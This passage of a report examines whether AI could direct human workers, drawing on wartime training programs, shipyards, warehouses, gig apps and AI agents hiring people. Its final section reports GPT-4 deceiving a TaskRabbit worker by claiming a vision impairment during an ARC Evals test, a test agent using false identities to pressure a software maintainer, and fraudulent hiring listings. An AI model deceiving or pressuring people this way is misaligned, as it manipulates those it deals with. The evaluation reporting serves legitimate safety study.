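Some key points were facts that could be passed on in one sentence. The War Manpower Commission quotes a brass company that had been scrapping 1,770 pieces in every run of 9,600. Teaching one key point reduced the scrap to 25. If the report is accurate, the company had been losing nearly a fifth of its output because workers lacked what Collins would call relational knowledge, which someone could have told them all along.

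AI-directed labor would change the fourth step, because an AI would not need to taper off its coaching. The wartime supervisor tapered it off because other newcomers were waiting.

### Teaching the teachers

Training Within Industry reached large numbers of people because it mostly trained trainers. A prospective trainer, often on loan from a private company, took a course of about a week. The trainer then led groups of ten supervisors through five two-hour sessions. In four of the sessions, the supervisors practiced on jobs from their own departments. A trainer who taught a new group every week could reach about 500 supervisors in a year. If each supervisor then taught ten newcomers their jobs, the trainer would have indirectly trained about 5,000 people.

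By the time the service closed in September 1945, it had issued just over a million certificates for job instruction, according to Huntzinger. Most of the other 745,000 or so certificates were for two companion courses. Job Methods taught supervisors to question each detail of a job and simplify it, and Job Relations taught them to handle grievances and lead a team. The courses reached 16,511 plants and unions.

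Even this system ran out of instructors. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2022) draws on records of all 11,575 firms that applied for the training and reports that 48 percent never received any. The service had 415 staff at its peak, and to save time it prepared each instructor to teach only one of the courses.

The training also came late. Only 8 percent of the firms that received it had any before 1943, by which time shipyards and aircraft plants had hired a large part of their new workers. Training Within Industry therefore cannot explain most of the early expansion, and many companies had to find their own ways of using novices.

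### Did the training work?

Plants that used the courses reported large improvements. The service collected these reports seven times, and Huntzinger reproduces the share of plants that claimed an improvement of at least 25 percent.

| Improvement of 25 percent or more | May 1943 | February 1944 | September 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production increased | 37% | 62% | 86% |
| Training time reduced | 48% | 79% | 100% |
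| Labor saved | 11% | 47% | 88% |
| Scrap reduced | 11% | 53% | 55% |
| Grievances reduced | not reported | 55% | 100% |

The figure of 100 percent is suspect. The numbers come from statements that plants volunteered, more than 600 of them according to *Training for Impact*, and a plant with disappointing results had little reason to send one in. The plants also had nothing to compare their results with, and a factory that had just started making a new product would have improved quickly anyway.

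Individual reports have the same weakness. A steel company told the service that it could now train an overhead crane operator in less than seven days, down from six weeks. A shipyard said that a crew of 70, most of them women, did 10 percent more work than an earlier crew of 85, or about a third more per person. Better teaching may explain all of these gains, but the shipyard crew would also have benefited from practice and perhaps from better equipment.

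The shortage of instructors let Bianchi and Giorcelli test the program's effects. Which firms got training depended largely on how many instructors the service had for each course in a firm's district when the firm applied. Trained and untrained applicants had looked similar before the training, and their sales and productivity had followed the same trends. The economists compared changes in sales and productivity from five years before the training to ten years after it, among firms in the same county and industry that had applied on the same date.

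Trained firms' sales rose 5.3 percent within a year, relative to those of untrained firms. The gap reached 21.7 percent in the eighth year and was 16 percent in the tenth. Productivity, measured as output relative to all the inputs a firm used, was 6 percent higher at first and 27 percent higher after ten years. Ninety percent of trained firms survived at least ten years, compared with 64 percent of the others. Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reran the analysis with other statistical methods and a different selection of firms, and found similar results. They used the original data, so their check would not reveal mistakes in the wartime records.

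These effects are large for ten hours of classes per course, and they support the claim that better-run organizations could raise output without better machines. But they are far smaller than the roughly tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar guess at. An AI that coached every worker all day would be a much stronger treatment than a short course for supervisors, but nobody can infer its effect from this study.

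Job Relations had the largest effect on every outcome, and firms that took it paid more performance bonuses and had fewer strikes. Job Instruction raised sales and productivity but not firms' return on assets. The study does not measure how quickly novices learned, so it cannot confirm the reports of shorter training. It does suggest that companies gained more from teaching supervisors to get along with people than from teaching them to explain a job.

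### Liberty ships

Shipbuilding depended on novices more than almost any other industry. The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel derived from a British design. British shipbuilders had arrived in the United States in September 1940 with plans and authority to order sixty freighters, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*. American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships. Several of the largest yards, including those at Richmond, California, belonged to Henry Kaiser, whose companies had built dams and roads.

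Employment in American shipbuilding grew from fewer than 200,000 people in mid-1940 to about 1.7 million in late 1943. Even if every prewar worker had stayed, roughly nine in ten workers in late 1943 would have been newcomers.

The yards made this possible by redesigning the work. A traditional shipbuilder could do many jobs throughout a hull, but the wartime yards gave each person a narrow task. They assembled large sections on the ground before lifting them into place by crane, and they welded where older yards had riveted. On the ground, workers could turn a section so that most of its seams faced upward, the easiest position for welding. A new welder could start on those seams after a few weeks and leave overhead seams to someone with more experience.

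The first Liberty ships took about eight months from keel laying to delivery and more than a million hours of labor. By the end of 1943, a typical ship took about six weeks and roughly half as many hours. Construction time fell more than labor hours because a yard can finish a ship sooner by putting more people on it or by preparing more sections in advance. In the extreme case, Kaiser's workers launched the *Robert E. Peary* in November 1942, less than five days after laying its keel. They did this largely for publicity, and they had already built much of the ship in large sections.

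Economists summarize the fall in labor with a learning curve, which has the same form as the power law of practice:

$$H_N = H_1 N^{-b},$$

where $H_N$ is the labor needed for a yard's $N$th ship, $H_1$ is the labor for its first, and $b$ sets how steeply the hours fall. A government study in 1945 found that each doubling of a yard's total output cut the hours per ship by between 12 and 24 percent, depending on the yard. At 24 percent, a yard would halve its hours by about the sixth ship. At 12 percent it would need more than forty.

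For decades, the Liberty yards were a standard example of learning by doing, in which people get better at a job just by repeating it. But the curve only relates hours to the number of ships, and doesn't account for other changes that happened at the same time. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used National Archives records to account for the yards' investment in equipment, which markedly changed his estimates of the rate of learning.

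The reason is easy to see if equipment per worker grows along with the number of ships. Suppose it grows in proportion to $N^d$, and that a 1 percent increase in equipment per worker cuts hours by $a$ percent. The labor for the $N$th ship is then

$$H_N = H_1 N^{-(b+ad)}.$$

Someone who leaves out the equipment will measure $b+ad$ and attribute all of it to learning. With made-up values of 0.17 for $b$, 0.3 for $a$ and 0.5 for $d$, hours would fall 20 percent with each doubling, but learning alone would cut them only 11 percent.

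Yards kept adding equipment while they built ships. At Richmond, workers finished some ships before the shipyard itself was complete, according to Invention & Technology. In an early version of his paper, Thompson found that the impressive gains at Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, closely tracked increases in equipment per worker. Across military production, costs seem to have fallen about as much with time as with experience.

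Thompson also found that the yards had gained some of their speed by letting quality fall. He measured quality at Calship by the chance that a ship would later develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. A government board examined the wartime records of nearly 4,700 welded merchant ships and found fractures in about a fifth, though very few broke in two. In January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady*, from another Kaiser yard, cracked almost in half while docked in calm water.

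Inexperienced welders were only part of the reason hulls fractured. The steel of the time became brittle in the cold, and cracks tended to start at sharp corners in the design, such as those of the hatches. Poor welds gave cracks more places to start. Once started, a crack could run through a welded hull because there was no riveted joint to stop it. Judging AI-directed labor by hours per unit could be misleading in the same way, since those hours can fall for years before anyone learns how well the product holds up.

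In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson also estimated that yards lost much less know-how as workers left than earlier researchers had thought, and may have lost none. Much of the know-how was probably in the layout of the yard, the fixtures and the division of tasks, rather than in workers' heads and hands, so it stayed when a welder quit. This finding is more encouraging for the scenario, because an AI could plan those things without having to teach anyone a difficult movement.

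### Willow Run

Aircraft were harder to simplify. Ford agreed to build the B-24, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft, at a huge new plant at Willow Run, west of Detroit. Charles Sorensen, who ran Ford's production, had visited Consolidated's factory in San Diego and watched skilled workers fit each plane together by hand. He wanted to make bombers the way Ford made cars, from identical parts that people could join without adjusting them.

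To do this, Ford had to build the skill into its tools. Its engineers redrew much of the airplane and designed steel dies to press the parts and large fixtures to hold them during assembly. These dies suited a product that stayed the same for years, but the Army kept changing the bomber in response to combat. Many changes meant altering tools that Ford had just finished. Eventually, the Army and Ford kept the design fixed within each batch of planes and sent completed bombers elsewhere for modification.

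Construction of Willow Run began in the spring of 1941, but the plant completed only a few dozen bombers before the end of 1942, and people joked that it should be called "Will It Run". It took until the spring of 1944 to reach a rate of about one bomber an hour. The plant eventually produced more than 8,000 B-24s, including kits for assembly elsewhere.

Ford also struggled to find and keep workers. The plant was about an hour's drive from Detroit, gasoline and tires were rationed, and there was little housing nearby. Some families lived in trailers or tents. In one month Ford hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100 to the draft, other employers or the commute. Many of those who stayed were often absent. The government opened dormitories and temporary homes in 1943, nearly two years after construction of the plant began, and Ford moved some of the work to plants where workers already lived. Employment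 peaked at about 42,000, although early forecasts had gone as high as 100,000.

Ford built Willow Run from scratch, so it is a poor example of conversion. The Wright company also needed a new factory when it agreed in early 1940 to deliver 1,000 aircraft engines a month, as Training Within Industry's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant* describes. Its existing plant in New Jersey had already grown from 2,900 workers to 18,000 in about five years.

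Real conversions could be much faster when the new product resembled the old one. American companies stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, and Cadillac delivered its first light tank about two months later. Cadillac had already prepared for the change, and the tank ran on two of its car engines. How quickly today's car plants could switch to making robots would also depend on how much of their equipment they could reuse.

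### What AI could have supplied

A shortage of instructors held back the wartime courses, and this is the clearest case where AI could help. An AI that could teach one supervisor could teach all of them in the same week, in every course, and then coach the new workers directly. It could also write the job breakdowns for a whole factory at once.

Designers were scarce too. At Willow Run, AI might have redrawn the bomber and designed the tools in weeks, then worked out which dies each later change affected, but it could not have cut the steel. American production of machine tools rose about sixfold between 1939 and 1942, and they were still in short supply. Many modern machine tools run from programs that an AI could write, so a factory today needs fewer machinists, but it still needs the machines. If an AI kept improving its robots, each better design would make some of the existing tooling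 useless, as changes to the bomber did for Ford.

The war plants always needed a core of skilled people. Experienced grinders did the precision work, and experienced workers identified the key points of each job and showed newcomers the movements. AI could supply most of what these people knew. For jobs that still required manual skill, such as overhead welding, a factory would have to find a skilled worker or give a novice months to practice.

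Finally, the wartime workers had reasons to cooperate that an AI could not count on. Many wanted to help win the war, some valued the draft protection that came with certain jobs, and union leaders had promised not to strike. Workers put up with a lot, and those on the Manhattan Project even accepted not knowing what they were building. Even so, strikes continued, and workers left Willow Run as fast as Ford could hire them. Peacetime employers of AI-directed workers would have to rely mainly on pay and decent treatment, while asking many of those workers to build the machines that would replace them.

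## Warehouses and gig apps where software already gives the orders

Wartime employers needed human supervisors to tell newcomers what to do. In many warehouses and delivery companies, software now does much of that job. People still run these companies, choose the software's goals and handle what it can't. The software is far simpler than the AI in Shulman's scenario, because it chooses from a small set of short instructions. But people take orders from it all day for pay, a situation that the trials of AI assistants did not test.

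### One voice-directed pick

Picking means collecting the items in a customer's order from the shelves. It can account for 60 percent of warehouse labor, according to *Solving the Joint Order Batching and Picker Routing Problem for Large Instances* (2020). Pickers typically spend 55 percent of their time walking, 15 percent searching, 10 percent taking items off the shelf, and 20 percent on paperwork and other activities.

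The software first groups orders that one person can collect in a single trip, then plans the route. A picker could visit ten shelves in more than 3.6 million sequences, so the software often uses methods that find a good route without comparing every sequence.

Infios' *Voice picking* describes how a headset directs a warehouse picker through each pick. The headset announces a location, such as aisle 7, shelf B-14. The picker walks there and reads out the check digits, a short number posted at that spot. If the digits are correct, the headset announces the product and the quantity. The picker takes the items and says how many they took. According to Lucas Systems' *Voice Picking Introduction*, the software corrects wrong answers and then sends the picker to the next location.

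Software can follow a worker's progress much more easily with check digits than with a camera, because the warehouse has labeled every shelf and the worker reports each step in a form the software can check. But the digits will still match if someone has stocked the wrong product on the shelf, so some warehouses also have pickers read out part of the product code. The digits don't catch a miscount either, such as when a picker says "three" after taking two.

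Many warehouses also compare each worker's time with a standard. A simple standard for one stop is

$$T = \frac{d}{v} + c + nh,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the shelf, $v$ is the expected walking speed, $c$ is the time for finding the spot and reading the digits, $n$ is the number of items, and $h$ is the handling time for each. With made-up values of 30 meters, 1.2 meters a second, 5 seconds, three items and 4 seconds, the standard is 42 seconds. A worker who takes 50 seconds is at 84 percent of the standard. In one company's distribution centers, pickers began to hear their own hourly rate after each order, and their output rose until it met and then exceeded the standard.

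Better instructions can speed up picking only so much, because walking and handling take most of the time. If software removed all the searching, paperwork and other activities, walking and handling would still take 65 percent of the original time, so a picker could collect at most 54 percent more. *Order Picking Experiment* (De Koster, de Vries and Stam, 2013) suggests that better grouping of orders could cut walking by 15 to 20 percent. Adding the larger cut would bring the total gain in output to at most about 85 percent, far short of Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold guess.

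To automate more of the work, Amazon changed the warehouse itself. At its site in Tracy, California, about 3,000 wheeled robots brought shelves to 1,500 workers who had previously walked to them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Amazon warehouse, robots outnumber humans 2 to 1*. Amazon automated the walking and kept people for the work done by hand, as Shulman's account would suggest.

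### Speed, errors and training

In *Behavioral Operations in Logistics*, de Vries compared headsets with the handheld terminals that many warehouses use. Fifty-four students and professional pickers used both tools in a warehouse built for the experiment and stocked with 1,000 wooden blocks. They practiced for ten minutes with each tool before a scored ten-minute run. They picked 45 order lines (a line is one product on an order) with the headset and 40 with the terminal, but this 12 percent advantage was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for personality and other differences. Mistakes affected 4.4 percent of orders with the headset and 5.6 percent with the terminal, a difference that could be due to chance.

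Professionals were faster and more accurate than university students when both used terminals, but had no clear advantage with the voice headset. This could mean that voice instructions make up for a lack of experience, but de Vries points out that the professionals had been trained on terminals and not on voice. In the larger project, with 363 participants, students and professionals were also about equally productive with voice. When lights on the shelves showed what to take, however, professionals were the fastest.

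Performance varied from person to person even in ten minutes of this simple work. Older people picked fewer lines by voice, perhaps because hearing and the ability to multitask decline with age. The least conscientious fifth of participants picked about 34 lines, compared with about 50 for those in the middle. An AI directing a whole population would encounter the same differences on harder jobs.

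In a field study at a food distributor in the southeastern United States, a voice system told pickers about mistakes immediately. Among 132 pickers, errors fell from 2.44 to 0.94 per thousand cases, and those who had made the most errors improved the most. At an auto-parts distributor, 14 pickers became 17 percent more productive when they switched from handheld scanners to voice. Their accuracy was about the same with voice (99.55 percent) as with scanners (99.80 percent), and well above the 96.5 percent achieved with paper. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore came from having a machine check each pick, whether by voice or scanner.

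Claims about training time are more dramatic and less reliable. In 2016 Amazon was reportedly training seasonal workers in as little as two days. strategy+business's *The Amazon Conundrum* says Amazon's training had previously taken six weeks, while The Week's *Here's how Amazon is preparing its warehouse workforce for the holidays* says training for conventional warehouse jobs usually takes up to six weeks. Zebra, which sells voice systems, reports that one customer cut training from 12 weeks to four. None of these figures comes from an independent study that checked how well workers could do the job afterward.

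Amazon's new workers trained for two days, compared with six weeks for earlier workers, because they had less to learn. The company had first taken much of the complexity out of the job, as the wartime lens factories had. HR Dive describes packers watching a screen that shows how to pack each item and which container to use, then waiting for a machine to dispense the tape. The short training is good evidence that software can direct people through simplified work, but it offers little evidence about whether a voice in an earpiece could guide someone through welding or plumbing, where the worker still has to make difficult movements.

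### One delivery order

Carnegie Mellon researchers introduced the term "algorithmic management" in a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers. These companies offer jobs one at a time to people they usually treat as self-employed. Food orders go through similar stages on different apps.

When a customer orders a meal, the software estimates when it will be ready and how soon each nearby courier could collect it. Sending the nearest courier can increase the total travel time. Suppose courier A is 2 minutes from one restaurant and 4 from another, while courier B is 3 minutes from the first and 12 from the second. If A goes to the first restaurant and B to the second, they travel for a total of 14 minutes. If they swap orders, the total is 7.

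A delivery app shows the courier an offer, usually with the pay, the distance and a short countdown. The software sets the pay, which may rise when couriers are scarce. If the courier declines, the software offers the job to someone else. If the courier accepts, the app shows the route, and the courier confirms each stop in the app, for example with a photograph or a code. Afterward, the customer can rate the courier. The app may give couriers with good records better offers and deactivate those with poor ratings, so that they can no longer work through it.

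Unlike warehouse employees sent to the next shelf, couriers can decline the jobs an app offers, though they may feel they have little choice. In *EU* (2026), workers in several countries told Human Rights Watch that bonuses, ratings and other pressures had pushed them to accept unsafe jobs. Many spent 30 to 50 percent of their working hours waiting unpaid for orders.

The app gives couriers an address and a route but doesn't teach them to cycle in traffic. Human Rights Watch cites a 2026 study by the Technical University of Dresden, in which German delivery riders averaged nearly one traffic accident a year, but about five a year during their first year in the job. Beginners can evidently start work quickly under an app's direction while still lacking an important skill.

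### How quickly companies found the workers

In 2016 Amazon planned to add 120,000 temporary workers to its American warehouses for the holiday season, an increase of about 40 percent. It had about 1.58 million employees worldwide at the end of 2025, including people outside warehouses, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots*.

Gig apps grew even faster in their early years. By Uber's count, its active drivers in the United States rose from almost none in mid-2012 to about 160,000 at the end of 2014. *The EU Platform Work Directive* (O'Byrne, 2026) reports that more than 28 million people in the European Union worked through platforms in 2022, and that forecasters expected 43 million by 2025, or growth of about 15 percent a year. News reports and campaigners now often give 43 million as the current number, but it matches the old forecast and may not come from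 a new count. The figure also includes translators and other people who work online, so the number doing physical work is smaller.

These figures show that companies can assemble a large workforce within months or a few years when software assigns the work, but not that the software was the main reason. The wartime shipyards, with paper records and human foremen, took on far more people than Uber did in its early years. Most American adults already knew how to drive, so Uber could recruit people who had a license and usually a car. Apps can also sign up more people than they need, because waiting workers often cost them nothing. An AI that needed electricians would have to find trained people or train new ones, who would probably expect to be paid during weeks of training.

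### Pace and injuries

Software that measures every task makes it easy to demand a faster pace. In November 2026 New York's labor department began investigating JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 workers, as Irizarry Aponte reports in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*. One worker said supervisors had asked for 150 units an hour, while internal messages called 250 the "new normal". At 250, a worker has just over 14 seconds for each unit. Amazon said it does not use fixed quotas.

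The injury figures are also disputed. Amazon reports that its worldwide recordable injury rate fell 43 percent between 2019 and 2025, and that its rate of injuries that caused people to miss work fell 70 percent. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found that Amazon's serious injury rate in the United States was still nearly twice that of other warehouses in 2024. These findings can both be right, because Amazon's injury rate could fall sharply and still be higher than that of other warehouses.

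Amazon also said that its 2023 rate of 6.5 injuries per 100 employees was comparable to the average for large warehouses. Fanger (2024) explains in *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* that Amazon employed 79 percent of the workers in that category, so its own rate largely determined the average. Amazon had 86 percent of the injuries, leaving the other large warehouses with 14 percent of the injuries and 21 percent of the workers, which implies that Amazon's rate was about 1.6 times theirs. It was almost three times Walmart's. Walmart's warehouses also use software to direct workers, so the difference probably depends on how managers use such systems and how fast they want people to work.

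A study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, described by IBTimes UK, compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots, drawing partly on records from 2016 to 2019. Warehouses with robots had 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more of the less severe ones, such as strains. The researchers found signs that faster work contributed to the increase. The study does not prove that robots caused either difference, but the pattern makes sense if robots take over heavy lifting and people repeat the remaining movements more often.

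Engadget's *Amazon ignored internal studies on injuries, Senate investigation claims* describes two internal Amazon studies of how the pace of work affects injuries. One estimated how many repetitive movements a person could make before the risk of injury rose substantially, and found that workers were exceeding that number. The other linked speed to injuries. Both recommended a slower pace, but executives rejected the recommendations. Amazon replied that the documents, from 2020 and 2021, were out of date. If the Senate committee's account is right, the company knew enough to protect its workers but chose output instead. A more capable AI would not change that choice unless its instructions gave enough weight to safety.

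### How workers push back

Workers soon learn what the software measures. In 2019 a television station in Washington reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together for a minute or two. The software registered a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers logged back in. The following year, Amazon delivery drivers near Chicago hung phones in trees close to a store so that the software would treat the drivers as the nearest available.

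Such tricks work because the software relies on a few signals, such as a phone's location. An AI that watched through a camera would be harder to fool this way, but workers could still work more slowly than they are able to. They have good reason to if working faster raises their target, which economists call the ratchet effect. Amazon workers told members of the European Parliament that this happens, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP*. Amazon's managers denied monitoring individual employees. The ratchet effect would be a particular problem for an AI trying to learn from its workers, because people who expect a higher target may also keep quiet about a faster way to do the job.

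Drivers and warehouse workers have organized openly too. Uber and Lyft drivers in several countries logged off in protest in May 2019, shortly before Uber went public. In 2022, JFK8 became the first unionized Amazon warehouse in the United States. Its workers later joined the Teamsters, who led a strike at several Amazon sites in December 2024. None of these actions stopped the companies for long.

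Before the pandemic, turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150 percent a year, according to a 2021 newspaper investigation. At that rate, a warehouse with 1,000 jobs has to hire about 1,500 people a year. Employers can afford this because training is short, and they have less reason to keep people when anyone can learn the work in two days. Turnover would cost them more if AI-directed work took months of practice, because each departure would waste that practice.

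Millions of people accept orders from software, but that is weak evidence that they like it. In a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, cited by Human Rights Watch, the average courier worked 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. People who work on those terms probably have few better options. Office workers who lose good jobs to AI might be less willing to take such orders, at least while they have savings or other income.

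### The laws

The EU Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until December 2, 2026 to write its rules into national law. According to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (444, 2026), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so by then. Several others had met some of the requirements or already had similar laws.

Under the directive, a platform worker is presumed to be an employee if the facts show that the company directs and controls the work. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the company must then prove otherwise, and that a contract calling the worker self-employed will carry little weight if the app effectively manages them. A platform whose AI told workers how to move their hands would find it hard to deny that it was directing them.

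Other rules would limit the AI itself. Platforms must explain their automated systems and let workers contest important decisions before a human reviewer. They may not track off-duty workers or process data about any worker's emotional state. This last ban could make it illegal for an AI coach to listen for fear or frustration in a worker's voice, even if it did so to help the worker by slowing down.

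Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that the directive covers platforms that arrange work at a customer's request. The directive therefore would not usually apply to a warehouse or factory that uses software to direct its own employees. The European Commission planned to address algorithmic management more broadly in a Quality Jobs Act, expected on December 15, 2026.

American states have concentrated on warehouse quotas. California requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing and forbids quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the bathroom. The state fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 over two warehouses, according to the Associated Press's *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (2024). New York also requires written quotas, one of the issues in the JFK8 investigation. A federal bill introduced in 2024 would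 have gone further by banning employers from timing the seconds between a worker's scans.

These laws are hard to apply to software that adjusts its demands on each worker from minute to minute. If an AI keeps requiring slightly more work without ever setting a fixed number, a court may have to decide whether that is a quota. The European directive is clearer on dismissal, because it bans firing by algorithm. An AI could plan a platform's work and direct every courier, but a person would have to decide whether to dismiss one. In a Las Vegas lawsuit described in Black Enterprise's *Amazon Warehouse Worker Fired While Recovering From On-The-Job Injuries, Lawsuit Says*, a worker alleges that Amazon's attendance system recorded his approved medical leave as unexcused absence and automatically dismissed him five days after the leave began.

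## AI agents that have hired people

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a bank card to pursue a goal over many steps. In warehouses and gig apps, a company recruits the workers and decides what the software is for, but in a few cases since 2023, an agent has chosen, instructed or paid people itself. These cases are small, and several were tests or publicity stunts, but they are the only direct evidence on whether an AI can get people to act for it.

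### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case dates from before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Vice reported that the model had tricked a person to achieve its goal. The testers' transcript, published in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, shows that the model had a lot of help.

ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It told GPT-4 to hire a person to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. The testers gave the model a false name, an email address, a debit card with $250 on it and a login for TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and gave it the contents of each page as text.

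The model wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker from the list and answered a question about which email address to use. The worker opened the account about six minutes later. But when the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed passing it to a second copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. The researcher deleted this proposal and added a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot.

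After another puzzle appeared, the worker jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse, then claimed to have a vision impairment. The published part of the prompt contained no instruction to lie about this, although the testers had supplied the false name. The worker solved the puzzle, and the model left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

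So a 2023 model could brief a willing worker, and could deceive one without being told to. It did not come up with the idea of hiring someone or obtain the money, and the job involved no physical work. People also don't always do what an agent asks. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a test agent had used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused.

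### Hiring through RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people, mainly for tasks in the physical world. Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and co-founder Patricia Tani launched it at the start of February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how it works.

1. A developer connects an agent to the site, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets language models use outside software.
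2. The agent searches a directory of people by location, skill and hourly rate. It can message someone directly, or post a "bounty", an advertisement with instructions and a price, and choose among the applicants.
3. The site holds the agent's money while the person does the job.
4. The worker uploads proof, typically a photograph marked with the time or place. The agent checks it and releases the payment.

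At launch the site paid in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. One agent offered $100 for someone to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. Other typical jobs were checking that a shop's address existed and watering a tree, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). In a more practical example from Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

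In jobs like these, the agent specifies the result and leaves the method to the worker. Most adults already know how to do a job such as delivering beer, so RentAHuman tests recruitment, checking and payment. It provides little evidence on whether instructions can replace skill.

### Plenty of people, little work

Within two weeks the site had 539,000 registered workers by the company's own count, though registering took little effort. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that when the site claimed more than 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Only 13 percent of users had connected a digital wallet, so most could not yet receive payment in stablecoins.

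Press reports in February put the number of job advertisements at more than 11,000. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all the publicly visible advertisements on February 20 and found 303. Together these offered places for 12,049 workers, exactly the number of "bounties" shown on the site's homepage, so the press reports were probably counting places too. A single advertisement could offer hundreds of places, for example by asking 500 people to follow a social media account for a dollar each.

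The typical listing had 29 applicants. Mehta and Deshkumar give inconsistent totals for filled places, but all are below 3 percent of the places on offer. Landes describes a $40 job collecting a package from a San Francisco post office, which attracted 30 applicants and was still not done after two days. Something other than a shortage of applicants evidently caused the delay.

The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers looked for work on the site and earned nothing, as he describes in *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), reprinted by Ars Technica. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him even when he asked for only $5 an hour, so he started applying for jobs himself. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic for an AI startup, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages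 in 24 hours.

In March, Becher reported more than 590,000 registered workers, and Tani said that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if each job had gone to a different person, about one registered worker in a hundred would have had any work.

An independent count at the end of May suggests demand remained low. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531. After he removed promotions and other entries that asked for no work, 779 remained, and just under half required someone to act in the physical world. The sample was neither random nor complete. Two rival sites were nearly empty, and when he looked again in August, one had no open jobs and the other had four.

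The company has continued to grow by its own measures. Its homepage, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile on the startup investor's website, Liteplo claims monthly revenue of $20,000 within two weeks of launch. The company could have earned that with little completed work, because workers can pay $9.99 a month for a verified account, and about 2,000 subscriptions would bring in the same amount. The profile also mentions an AI-managed laundromat as one of several "live deployments". A laundromat would test how well an AI directs workers better than a string of errands would, since somebody has to keep the machines running every day, but the company gives no results for it.

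### Who was doing the hiring

A site for AI employers may have few of them. Gizmodo doubted that agents were posting the early tasks on their own. The popular job holding a sign was a contest that would pay only three entrants, and a business that Liteplo presented as a real client was his own employer. Rogers likewise found that human owners were closely managing supposedly independent agents to promote AI startups.

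The independent counts do not show how many agents there were. In February, about a third of listings came through MCP or another interface meant for software. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which is hard to do by hand. But people can use these interfaces too, and the site labeled nearly every requester as human, including all who posted through them. By the end of May, 72 of the 779 tasks had labels linking them to an agent or bot, and these 72 appeared under only 20 displayed names. The labels come from users or the site, and YeckehZaare warns that they do not prove an AI was acting independently.

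A few listings look fully automated. In one series, workers had to phone an organization, apparently a public library, and send the answers in a fixed format to an address where a program would collect them. Another listing, posted through MCP, was for delivering a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that a human had reviewed this listing, though they couldn't rule it out.

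They also found requests that look like fraud. Eight listings were for creating online accounts in bulk, and another was for impersonating a software engineer in job interviews. Workers saw only the task, not its purpose or who was behind it, as in Shulman's scenario of an AI hiring people under false pretenses. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that a rule that checks listings one by one would miss a harmful project split into harmless errands. It adds that the early findings about RentAHuman need repeating on other sites.

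### Proof and payment

An agent without a camera at the scene depends on what the worker sends back. In YeckehZaare's sample, 58 percent of tasks included a request for written confirmation, 37 percent for a photograph and 27 percent for a video. Only 11 percent included a request for proof of the worker's location. A photograph is good evidence that a sign is standing on a street corner, but poor evidence that a bolt is tight or a pipe will not leak. Warehouse software can check work against labeled shelves, but an agent that hires strangers in unfamiliar places cannot.

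Asking for more proof makes cheating harder but takes more of the worker's time and reduces their privacy. Nearly a third of the tasks required evidence of identity, and almost a fifth required work, availability or evidence on several occasions. People may accept this for a well-paid job, but it's a lot to ask for a $10 errand.

Workers have to trust the agent too. One of the February study's two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. The requester gained a follower before it owed any payment. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. Some of these requesters may have got work without paying for it, though others may have closed a job they no longer needed. According to Becher, the founders were correcting payment errors by hand, so a worker's complaint still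 reached a human.

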